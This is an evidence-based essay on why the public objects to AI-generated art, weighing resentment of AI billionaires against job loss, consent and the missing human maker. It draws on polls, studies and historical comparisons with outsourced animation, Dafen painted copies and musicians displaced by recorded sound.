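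In YouGov's *Billionaires* (2026), a survey of 1,097 US citizens between 9 and 14 March, 52% wanted the federal government to try to reduce billionaires' share of the country's wealth, 26% did not and 22% weren't sure. In a June survey by the research firm Verasight, nearly seven in ten Americans supported making AI firms hand half their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64% among people who heard that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, backed the idea (InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026)).

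In a poll by Blue Rose Research, 55% agreed that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the American jobs it eliminates, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. That was nearly double the support for letting the companies profit as much as the free market allows. Since the first statement combines two demands, someone who cares only about lost jobs could agree with it as readily as someone who thinks the companies are too rich.

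Another Blue Rose question offered a choice between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving tech companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. Nearly 60% chose helping workers. The wording makes the second option unappealing, so the result probably overstates hostility to tech companies. Blue Rose also found that 64% thought things in America were "rigged for the elite", but that question wasn't about AI. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, though it had risen faster than any other.

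Distrust of the industry's leaders is most visible among young adults. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, describes a survey for CNBC that asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine executives to act responsibly on AI. Among them, 71% said they didn't trust Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, 70% Elon Musk and 69% Sam Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, but only 35% trusted him.

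The polls show clearly that many Americans fear for jobs, distrust AI executives and want the wealth shared, but none of the published results is about art. The closest is a Quinnipiac question about AI-generated images and sound in political advertisements. Of those asked, 38% wanted the government to ban them and another 45% wanted them labelled, but respondents were probably thinking about deception.

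Comparing separate polls can't fill the gap. Pew found that 49% of Americans would like a painting less if AI had made it, and YouGov found that 52% want billionaires to hold less of the wealth, but these figures don't show how many people hold both opinions. That share could be anywhere from 1% to 49%. It would be about 25% (0.49 × 0.52) if the opinions were unrelated, and 49% if everyone who objected to the painting also resented billionaires.

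Young adults distrust the executives and also object most to AI-made paintings. This is weak evidence that the distrust causes the objection, because young people differ from older ones in many other ways. In the Quinnipiac poll, Generation Z was also the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 81%, so young people's fear for their careers could produce the same pattern without any special dislike of billionaires.

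### Many grievances under one slogan

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), by the AI researcher Luccioni and the philosopher LaCroix, examines what people are protesting against. They point out that "AI" may refer to a chatbot, a data centre, a medical scanner or an imaginary superintelligence. Protest posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. They sort the harms behind the anger into environmental, educational, economic, artistic and political ones.

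For art, they list job cuts at entertainment companies, studios that make artists use AI, and writers who lost book deals after being accused of secretly using AI. They think artists have come to reject the technology as a whole because they have to use it to keep work and avoid it to keep their reputation. In this account, the artists' anger comes from how employers, publishers and audiences treat them, and they could feel it without thinking about who owns OpenAI.

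Luccioni and LaCroix do want people to be angry at companies. They argue that protest against "AI" makes a scapegoat of the technology, which draws attention away from the firms and even helps them by making their products seem powerful. This argument is in tension with the explanation that protesters are angry at billionaires, because protesters who were already aiming at the owners wouldn't need to be redirected. But the article is theoretical and has no survey, so it can't show how many protesters have the owners in mind.

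Limited evidence suggests that people often object to the pictures or to how developers made them. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) describes a study of reactions to AI art on TikTok, in which people disliked the pictures' unsettling or hyper-realistic look and the unfair copying of human artists' work. Neither complaint is about the wealth of AI companies' owners, although the second is about someone taking what isn't theirs.

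*ORIBA* (2025), a study of a role-play chatbot built to help artists who design original characters, found that these artists gave AI dialogue systems a mean score of 4.07 and image generators 3.07, with higher scores more favourable. The same companies often sell both, so artists who mainly resented the companies should have disliked both. One participant with a neutral view of chatbots said she would not change her mind about AI images until the question of authorship was settled. The study may understate hostility to the companies, because artists who agreed to test a chatbot were probably not the angriest.

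### Artists who object to profit

The best evidence that profit matters comes from *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews conducted with 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. The researchers invited artists with positive or negative views of AI, but most who came forward had negative views.

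Several people distinguished between using AI for oneself and making money from it. A fan fiction writer and embroiderer called personal use "fine, perhaps", but was "way less comfortable" if it took people's jobs or someone profited. A science-fiction writer and illustrator had few qualms about private use or not-for-profit public use, but wanted more regulation and transparency once money was involved. A musician said people feared replacement only because of the "need to extract profit from art".

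These answers fit Merchant's account better than Marshall's. The artists mostly talked about employers and clients who use AI to avoid paying people, and these can be small publishers as well as billionaires. One cartoonist described organisations using AI instead of hiring an illustrator as a "laziness problem", not necessarily an AI problem.

They objected to more than profit. Many called the training theft, and several thought AI art had no soul. The embroiderer who accepted personal use still felt guilty about once asking a chatbot to explain a technical concept. She had earned nothing from it, but she thought of the writers whose work had trained the model and the artists who had lost jobs.

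The artists were also an unusual group. Most were in their twenties, only one made a living mainly from art, and many made art as gifts and disliked commerce in general. People like these should be especially likely to oppose AI art out of resentment of profit, so finding that motive among them is weak evidence that it is common among the public.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about similar pictures from different sources. Suppose a hobbyist makes a picture with a commercial generator and posts it for free. Another person does the same with an openly shared model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. A large corporation uses a similar picture in an advertisement.

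| Reason for objecting | Hobbyist's free picture | Free picture from an open model | Corporation's advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pictures are bad | Depends on the picture | Depends on the picture | Depends on the picture |
| No person made it | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile |
| Training without consent | Hostile | Hostile, unless artists agreed to the training | Hostile |
| Lost work | Mild, if nobody would have paid for it | Mild, if nobody would have paid for it | Very hostile |
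| Anger at the owners | Mild, since a company gains a user | Little or none | Very hostile |

Even free AI images can provoke hostility. Taylor and colleagues describe the reaction to *Unfinished Painting*, one of the last works of the artist Keith Haring, who left it incomplete to represent the lives that AIDS cut short. In late 2023 someone posted a version completed by AI on social media, and people attacked it for disrespecting Haring and others who died of the disease. Profit doesn't seem to have been the issue, though this was a special case, because finishing that painting would be offensive however it was done. Many art forums on Reddit also restrict AI-generated posts, most of which presumably earn nothing, but moderators may just want to keep those posts from flooding the forums.

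There is little evidence on attitudes to openly shared models. The best-known is Stable Diffusion, which anyone can run at home without paying its developer. Karla Ortiz and other artists still sued the developer, along with other companies, over training. The lawsuit is what we would expect if artists object to training without their consent. It is weaker evidence about anger at the owners, because a company still developed the model.

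Corporate advertisements attract the loudest complaints, but the top comment on Coca-Cola's called it "soulless", objecting to the missing human and not the company's profits. Surveys don't show more hostility to businesses either. Gallup asked about businesses creating advertisements with AI, and Pew asked about a painting with no owner mentioned. In both surveys, 49% of all adults and 66% of those under 30 answered unfavourably. The questions differ too much for the exact match to mean anything, but if corporate ownership made people much more hostile, the shares would probably have differed.

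Luccioni and LaCroix report that the first feature film made entirely with AI to reach cinemas, a Chinese production, failed at the box office in October 2026. If trust in the country's leaders made people welcome AI, Chinese audiences should have been comparatively receptive. But films fail for many reasons, so this one case is only weak evidence against the argument about elites.

In the table, the predictions for anger at the owners and for concern about lost work are nearly the same. Two other cases would distinguish them. In the first, a tiny publisher replaces its only illustrator with an open model, so a person loses work but no billionaire gains. In the second, a technology giant pays an artist a full fee to make its advertisement with the company's own generator. People who care about work should object more to the first case, and people who resent billionaires should object more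 to the second.

### An experiment on ownership

No published study appears to have measured the same people's attitudes to both AI art and AI companies or billionaires, or to have tested whether attitudes to AI art depend on who owns the generator. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* comes closest. It found that a single underlying score describes people's attitudes to several uses of AI, but resentment of the companies is only one possible explanation for that score.

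Researchers could settle much of this by showing three groups the same picture. They would tell one group that a human made it, another that it came from a generator owned by a company whose founder is worth $200 billion, and the third that it came from a generator run by a public non-profit. They would also tell both AI groups that the artists had agreed to have their work used for training and that no illustrator had lost work.

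Suppose the average rating is 5.0 out of 7 for the human label, 4.3 for the billionaire's generator and 4.6 for the non-profit's. The billionaire's picture is rated 0.7 points below the human one and 0.3 points below the non-profit's. Ownership would then account for 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43%, of the penalty. If the billionaire explanation is wrong, the two AI groups should give about the same rating.

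The researchers should ask participants about billionaires and technology companies a week or two earlier, among questions on other subjects, so that the picture can't influence their answers. If resentment of the owners matters, the gap between the two AI groups should be widest among people who distrust the companies and close to zero among those who admire them.

People may also be kinder to anything from a non-profit. Adding two human-made pictures, one commissioned by the billionaire's company and one by the non-profit, would test this. If the company's picture loses by as much as its AI picture did, people are marking down the company whether or not the art is AI-made.

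Such an experiment would need to be larger than most label studies. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is 16 divided by the square of the expected effect size, d. Malecki and colleagues measured a label effect of d = 0.47 with around 160 people per group. If ownership explained half of an effect that size, d would be about 0.24, and each group would need about 280 people (16 ÷ 0.24²).

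### Whether AI art makes people dislike the companies

People may also come to dislike AI companies because of the art, for example if they keep seeing ugly generated pictures in search results or learn that a favourite song was made by AI. Luccioni and LaCroix describe a similar pattern among artists, whose bad experiences with AI in creative work lead them to reject the whole technology.

The survey of young adults gives some reason to doubt that dislike of AI pictures is the main source of the general public's distrust of the industry's leaders. The least trusted executive was Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments and the military. In the survey, 81% said they didn't trust him, followed by 79% for Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder. Both were less trusted than Altman, whose company makes one of the best-known image generators. A reader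 who commented on Sun's essay argued that disgust with AI belongs to a longer history of anger at big technology companies over social media and the harvesting of people's attention and data.

Seeing a single AI-labelled picture didn't make Malecki and colleagues' participants find AI more threatening. But the researchers didn't ask about AI companies, and seeing AI images on social media for years could have an effect that one picture doesn't.

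Researchers could test whether dislike of AI pictures leads to distrust of AI companies, or the reverse, by questioning the same people several times over a year or two about how much AI content they notice, how they feel about it and what they think of the companies. If the dislike comes first, people who grow tired of AI content should later think less of the companies. If the distrust comes first, people who already distrust the companies should become more hostile to AI pictures. Both could happen, with a disliked advertisement lowering the company's reputation and the lower reputation making the next advertisement harder to like.

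## Earlier protests against outsourced art production

Companies were outsourcing drawing, painting and animation, usually to cheaper studios or workers, long before image generators existed. When this happens, local artists lose work and the company saves money, as can happen with AI art, but people still make the pictures. If lost jobs and company profits explain the public's hostility to AI art, audiences should have been about as hostile to outsourced art.

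### How American television cartoons moved abroad

In the 1970s, Los Angeles television studios sent so much animation to foreign subcontractors that many local artists began to lose their jobs, according to *The ’50s through the ’90s*, The Animation Guild's history of the union. The Hollywood unions called this "runaway production". In 1979 the animators' union, Local 839, went on strike and won a "runaway clause", which required studios to guarantee local employment before sending work out of Los Angeles County. The strike lasted two weeks and took the studios by surprise, according to *Mouse in Transition* by Steve Hulett, who wrote stories for Disney's animated films at the time and later became the union's business representative.

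In 1982 the studios wanted to remove the clause. Disney, which had sent no work abroad in 1979 but had since begun to, rejected it outright. At a meeting of about 350 union members, two-thirds voted to strike. Hulett picketed Disney with a sign that showed Daffy Duck, another studio's character, and the words "Open Season on American Cartoons".

The strikers could do little to stop production. *Runaway Production* (Beckerman, 1982), an article in the trade paper Back Stage, reported that some producers finished their network shows overseas during the strike and that some artists came back to find that nobody needed them. One woman who had left the business to train as a nurse joked that she doubted anyone would send bedpans to Taiwan. After more than two months, 96 Disney artists resigned from the union and went back to work, and the union's national leaders ordered the local officers to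 end the strike. The business representative told Hulett that they had "nothing" to show for it.

Virtually all television animation then went overseas, along with ink-and-paint, the work of tracing and colouring the drawings. The union had 800 members left in 1987. Five years earlier, Beckerman had put the number of animation workers in the Los Angeles area at about 1,600, which suggests a steep fall, although some of those workers may not have been members. Filmation, the last studio to make its television cartoons entirely in the United States, closed in 1988.

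### What viewers seem to have thought

The people who protested in 1979 and 1982 had their own jobs at stake. Television crews filmed the first day of picketing at Disney, so some viewers must have heard about the dispute, but neither Hulett nor the union's history mentions a boycott or any other protest by the audience. Beckerman, who was on the artists' side, thought the strike might have worked only if television technicians had refused to show cartoons made overseas. He apparently didn't consider that viewers might refuse to watch them.

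The studios didn't expect viewers to mind either. In the Los Angeles Times' *Saturday Morning Turf Now Being Invaded* (1985), Joseph Barbera, co-founder of the cartoon studio Hanna-Barbera, said his staff could do the finest animation in the world, but nobody would pay for it and it would "not make that much difference, not for Saturday morning". He and William Hanna had already cut the drawings in a five-minute cartoon from about 26,000 to 800 or 900, and became the biggest supplier of Saturday morning cartoons.

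Filmation's *He-Man and the Masters of the Universe*, which was drawn in America, was the most popular children's show sold directly to local stations in 1985. Most of its viewers were children, so they probably did not choose it because it was drawn there. Their age also seriously weakens the whole comparison, because children rarely campaign to protect other people's jobs.

The jobs later came back, though protest had little to do with it. Disney's animation staff grew from 125 in 1985 to 1,500 in 1995 as animated films became popular again. The Los Angeles Times' *With Business Booming, Cartoonists Are Animated About Their Union* partly credits the revival to *The Simpsons*, whose producers sent much of its animation to South Korea. An outsourced show could create work in Los Angeles because American staff still designed the characters and drew the storyboards.

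By 1999 the union had changed its approach and was helping artists abroad to organise, so that their wages would rise and Hollywood producers would have less reason to leave. Its president, Tom Sito, said it had learned that "you can't build walls around L.A." Artists in Vancouver and Paris were trying to form unions with its help, but talks with artists in Japan had made no progress. Illustrators can't use this strategy against AI, because image generators aren't paid wages.

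### Banksy's opening for *The Simpsons*

In October 2010, *The Simpsons* aired an opening sequence by the British graffiti artist Banksy in which workers in an Asian sweatshop paint drawings for the show. Antenna's *Simpsonic Business as Usual?* (2010) describes the camera sinking through the floors, past the T-shirts, toys and DVDs that fans buy. Newsday's *Simpsons sweatshop satire Sunday stirs controversy* lists child workers, kittens going into a wood chipper to make stuffing for dolls, and a 20th Century Fox logo behind barbed wire. Executive producer Al Jean joked, "This is what you get when you outsource."

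The argument over the sequence was mostly about the show and its portrayal of Asian workers. The Week's *'The Simpsons' 'controversial' Banksy intro* quotes an Entertainment Weekly critic who asked whether the programme should make light of criticism of itself. Some of the strongest objections came from Seoul, where Nelson Shin's studio, Akom, animated the sequence. According to TIME's *South Korean Cartoonists Cry Foul Over The Simpsons*, Shin and his staff protested, and he called the storyboard "excessive and offending". The producers softened it a little, for example by replacing the animators' pointed Vietnamese hats with ordinary caps. A woman who had coloured drawings for the show in the 1990s told TIME that she sometimes worked until 2 a.m. but that it was mostly a normal job.

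None of these complaints was about the American artists who had lost work three decades earlier. That is some evidence that viewers who knew about outsourcing did not reject the cartoons on the artists' behalf, but Banksy's sequence was a joke about cruelty to workers and animals and did not mention American jobs. By the time it aired in 2010, a thirty-year-old viewer had also grown up with cartoons drawn abroad.

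### Dafen's hand-painted copies

Dafen, a village in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, produced outsourced oil paintings, much as studios in Seoul and Taipei produced outsourced cartoons. In 1989 Huang Jiang, a Hong Kong businessman, rented a building there and hired twenty painters to copy Picasso, Van Gogh and Leonardo. According to *Art Imitates Art*, an episode of the design podcast *99% Invisible*, the village sold to hotels and to chains such as Walmart, and at its height produced 60% of the world's oil paintings. Some buyers hung its pictures at home without knowing where they came from.

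When Western journalists discovered the village of Dafen in the early 2000s, many described an army of workers turning out counterfeits. The podcast's producers call this unfair, because Western buyers had created the demand and nobody thinks a $30 Klimt is real. The producers describe criticism of the copying but report no campaign on behalf of Western painters who might have lost sales.

The art historian Winnie Wong spent six years researching Dafen, worked as an apprentice in a Van Gogh studio there, and interviewed about 200 painters. Brice reports in an article for the University of California that Wong expected a giant factory but found no assembly line longer than three people. This doesn't match Huang's account of teaching painters to do one part each, some the sky and others the trees, though he was describing the village's early years. Wong also found that the painters disagreed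 about whether their work was art. One said he was doing "what Andy Warhol does", and others just wanted the money.

Wong argues that the Western idea of authenticity makes people treat copying as either all bad or all good, and that Americans value things less when they are easy to get. She compares American anxiety about manufacturing in China in the 1990s and early 2000s to today's unease about AI. On this view, a hand-painted copy and an AI-generated picture can disappoint a buyer for the same reason.

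One day in the Van Gogh studio, Wong saw some English-speaking teachers admire *The Starry Night*, though they couldn't remember why they recognised it. They left without buying it when she told them it was a replica. The same day, three Chinese construction workers stood in front of *Wheatfield with Crows*, which they knew was a copy, and discussed the psychological power of Van Gogh's last masterpiece. The teachers' reaction resembles the effect of an AI label, but a person had made the painting they saw by hand. So some of the value people miss in AI pictures may be originality, which human work can lack too. Two encounters can't show how common either reaction is.

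Dafen's painters now face cheaper competition themselves, from AI. In *Deconstructing art*, He Huifeng reported that the village was quiet and its artists were losing orders to AI. The 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and China's property slump had already hurt sales, so it is hard to say how much of the decline is due to AI.

### The musicians who appealed to audiences

Half a century before the animators' strikes, American musicians lost work to recorded sound. Cinemas had employed them to accompany silent films, and dismissed them when films with recorded sound arrived in the late 1920s. In 1930 their union, the American Federation of Musicians, formed the Music Defense League and paid for newspaper advertisements across the country. The advertisements showed robots as musicians and invited readers to sign up as opponents of "canned music" in theatres.

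Unlike the animators, who picketed their employers, the musicians asked the audience for help, arguing mainly that mechanical music lacks feeling. People who call AI pictures "soulless" make much the same complaint. Audiences still kept going to sound films, and the theatre orchestras never returned.

The musicians' defeat suggests that audiences can notice a machine replacing artists, hear the case against it, and still accept the result. Cinema audiences could tell that the band had gone. But a film soundtrack was a recording of human players who had agreed to perform and were paid, whereas two of the main complaints about AI music are the lack of consent and payment. People may also have disliked losing the band but liked talking films more, and ticket sales don't measure those feelings separately.

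### Experiments on replacement by people and by machines

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that most people would rather see workers replaced by other people than by robots, but that the preference reverses when they imagine losing their own job. Participants read about a company that planned to replace staff with either new employees or robots. When the jobs were other people's, 67% preferred human replacements, but only 40% did when the job was their own, according to Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*. People compare themselves with a robot less than with another person, so being replaced by one hurts their self-respect less, though they see robots as the greater threat to their future income.

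Most people are observers when an illustrator loses a commission, so these results predict that they will mind AI more than outsourcing. The results also predict that artists will be less hurt by losing work to AI than to a cheaper artist. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, suggested that unions might resist automation less than outsourcing (Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019)). But artists seem to be an exception, since almost every professional in Jiang and colleagues' survey disliked generative AI. Perhaps a machine that draws threatens an artist's self-respect in a way that a warehouse robot doesn't threaten a packer's.

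People object more when a company sends jobs abroad than when it gives them to new staff at home. In *Collective Layoffs and Offshoring* (Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues, 2025), nine experiments with 5,568 people and 29,045 responses from an online community showed that consumers react more negatively to mass layoffs when a company moves the work overseas than when it automates the work. The reaction was stronger when the workers were in the consumers' own country and the company was domestic. The researchers think people expect companies to support the society they belong to. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Outsourcing vs. Offshoring*, people tend to see automation as inevitable or at least excusable.

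An experiment on trade policy found the same ranking. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) gave 5,685 Americans a made-up news article about a clothing factory. In most versions, the factory was about to close, putting 900 jobs at risk, and only the cause varied. A control group read about the same factory without the closure. Everyone then chose whether the government should do nothing, help the workers financially or restrict imports.

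| Cause given in the article | Wanted to restrict imports |
|---|---|
| No closure | 9% |
| Bad management | 10% |
| New technology | 14% |
| Outsourcing to France | 23% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia | 29% |

Job losses from outsourcing to Cambodia raised support for import limits by 20 percentage points, while the same number of losses from new technology raised it by 5. Part of this gap makes sense because a tariff can discourage outsourcing but doesn't stop a company from buying machines. Still, the France and Cambodia scenarios differ only in the country named, so people evidently care about how jobs disappear as well as how many.

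The experiments on layoffs and trade suggest that if the public opposed AI art mainly because of lost jobs, cartoons drawn abroad should have caused at least as much anger. There is little sign that they did. But those experiments were not about art, and people may care more about who draws a picture than about who sews a shirt.

In *Botsourcing and Outsourcing*, Waytz and Norton (2014) asked 103 online workers how comfortable they would be with robots taking over their tasks. The average was 3.17 out of 7 for tasks that need thinking and 2.57 for tasks that need feeling. In another experiment, they described the same jobs, such as heart surgeon and accountant, in terms of thought to some people and in terms of emotion to others. Comfort with robots replacing people was 4.01 with the thought description and 3.34 with the emotion description. Most people probably think of art as work that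 needs feeling, so they are likely to mind a machine making it more than a machine doing accounts.

The experiments closest to AI art attributed the same picture to different makers. In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2021), 322 people imagined they were doctors buying a printed poster of a skull. They saw two posters side by side and gave a score from 1 (would buy the left one) to 7 (would buy the right one). Half read that a human had designed the right-hand poster and an algorithm the left, and the other half read the reverse.

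| Purpose of the poster | Right poster by a human | Right poster by an algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorating the office | 4.39 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| Explaining anatomy to patients | 4.30 | 3.25 | 1.05 |

Who made the poster mattered about twice as much when it was decoration. A further study with 402 people compared a human painter with a drawing robot and found differences of 2.32 and 1.01. Participants also preferred human work for tattoos, even though they read that a tattooist and a robot would produce identical results.

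The researchers argue that people want things that express their personality to be unusual, and associate machines with identical copies. In an experiment on glasses, people wanted frames to be more unusual than lenses, which partly explained why they preferred human-made products more strongly for frames. Participants preferred human work even though no worker lost a job and no company got rich in any of these stories, so people can dislike machine-made pictures without being angry about jobs or wealth.

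### How AI art differs from outsourced art

AI art and outsourced art differ in at least six ways that could affect the public's reaction.

| | Outsourced art | AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | Mainly animators in one city | Illustrators and designers in many countries, often freelance |
| Who profits | Studios and networks, with some income for artists abroad | AI companies, and clients who save on fees |
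| Human maker | Artists draw or paint every picture | A person writes a prompt and picks a result |
| Consent | Studios supply designs they own; Dafen copied mostly old masterpieces | Developers trained many generators on living artists' work without asking |
| Visibility to the audience | Low, apart from names in the credits | Often high, through labels, a familiar style and public argument |
| Social media | Did not exist during the strikes | Lets artists reach a large audience at once |

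Of the differences between outsourcing and AI generation, the loss of the human maker has the best experimental support, from both the label experiments and the poster studies. When a studio outsources, people still make the pictures. Hanna-Barbera's staff in Los Angeles designed the characters and drew the key poses, and artists in Taiwan and Australia did the rest. A generator can replace both groups. Granulo and colleagues suggest that buyers may accept machines more readily for carrying out a human design than for producing the design. If so, outsourced cartoons would also be easier to accept than fully generated ones.

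Differences in consent probably matter too, especially to artists. The cartoon industry did not treat its artists generously. Hanna and Barbera created *Tom and Jerry* as employees of the film studio MGM, which kept all the rights, and Barbera complained that the studio earned millions from repeats without sending them "a coupon". But they had agreed to work there, whereas the illustrators whose pictures developers used to train AI models had no agreement with the developers. People who object to AI art as theft therefore have no equivalent objection to cartoons drawn in Seoul.

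Jobs and profits could still explain part of the difference if AI threatens more people. An accountant watching the 1982 strike had no reason to expect that a studio in Taiwan would do her job next. Most Americans now expect AI to reduce job opportunities, so an accountant today may see an illustrator's loss as a warning. The heads of the largest AI companies are also famous and in some cases immensely rich, whereas Taft Broadcasting, which bought Hanna-Barbera for $12.5 million in 1967, was not widely known. The weak protest against outsourced cartoons is therefore evidence against the idea that any job loss turns audiences against art, but it is not much evidence about the effect of anger at billionaires.

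Differences in visibility could produce a large difference in protest even if people's attitudes were the same. Suppose 40% of adults would object to a cartoon if they knew a studio had sent the drawing abroad to save money, but only 5% know. If awareness is unrelated to attitude, 2% of adults object (0.40 × 0.05). If the same 40% would object to an AI-generated cartoon and 60% know that AI made it, 24% object, twelve times as many.

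Social media could widen this gap by informing more people and helping objectors find one another. The strikers of 1982 had picket signs and coverage from a couple of television crews, while the letter against Christie's gathered thousands of names online. But social media can't be the whole explanation. It was already widespread by 2010, when Banksy's sequence drew its audience's attention to outsourcing, and the argument that followed was not about displaced artists.

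### The missing polls

No poll from the 1970s or 1980s appears to have asked Americans what they thought of sending animation abroad. Viewers left little other evidence of their opinions, perhaps because they did not care, did not know, or disliked it but had no easy way to say so. Letters in television network archives might help, though people who write letters are as unrepresentative as people who comment on YouTube. Public opinion of the musicians' campaign is also hard to judge, because national polls based on samples of the population began only in the mid-1930s.

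Without those polls, nobody can say how much more hostile the public is to AI art than it was to outsourced art. The gap could be large, or it could be mainly a matter of louder protest. Researchers could measure today's attitudes by showing people the same cartoon frame with one of three descriptions: that artists in Los Angeles drew it, that a Korean studio drew it after the Los Angeles artists lost their jobs, or that AI generated it after the same layoffs. If ratings fell as far for the Korean frame as for the AI one, lost jobs would be a good explanation. If they fell only for the AI frame, people would have to be objecting to the machine or to how developers built it. However, today's participants have watched foreign-drawn cartoons all their lives and may accept outsourcing more easily than viewers did in 1982.
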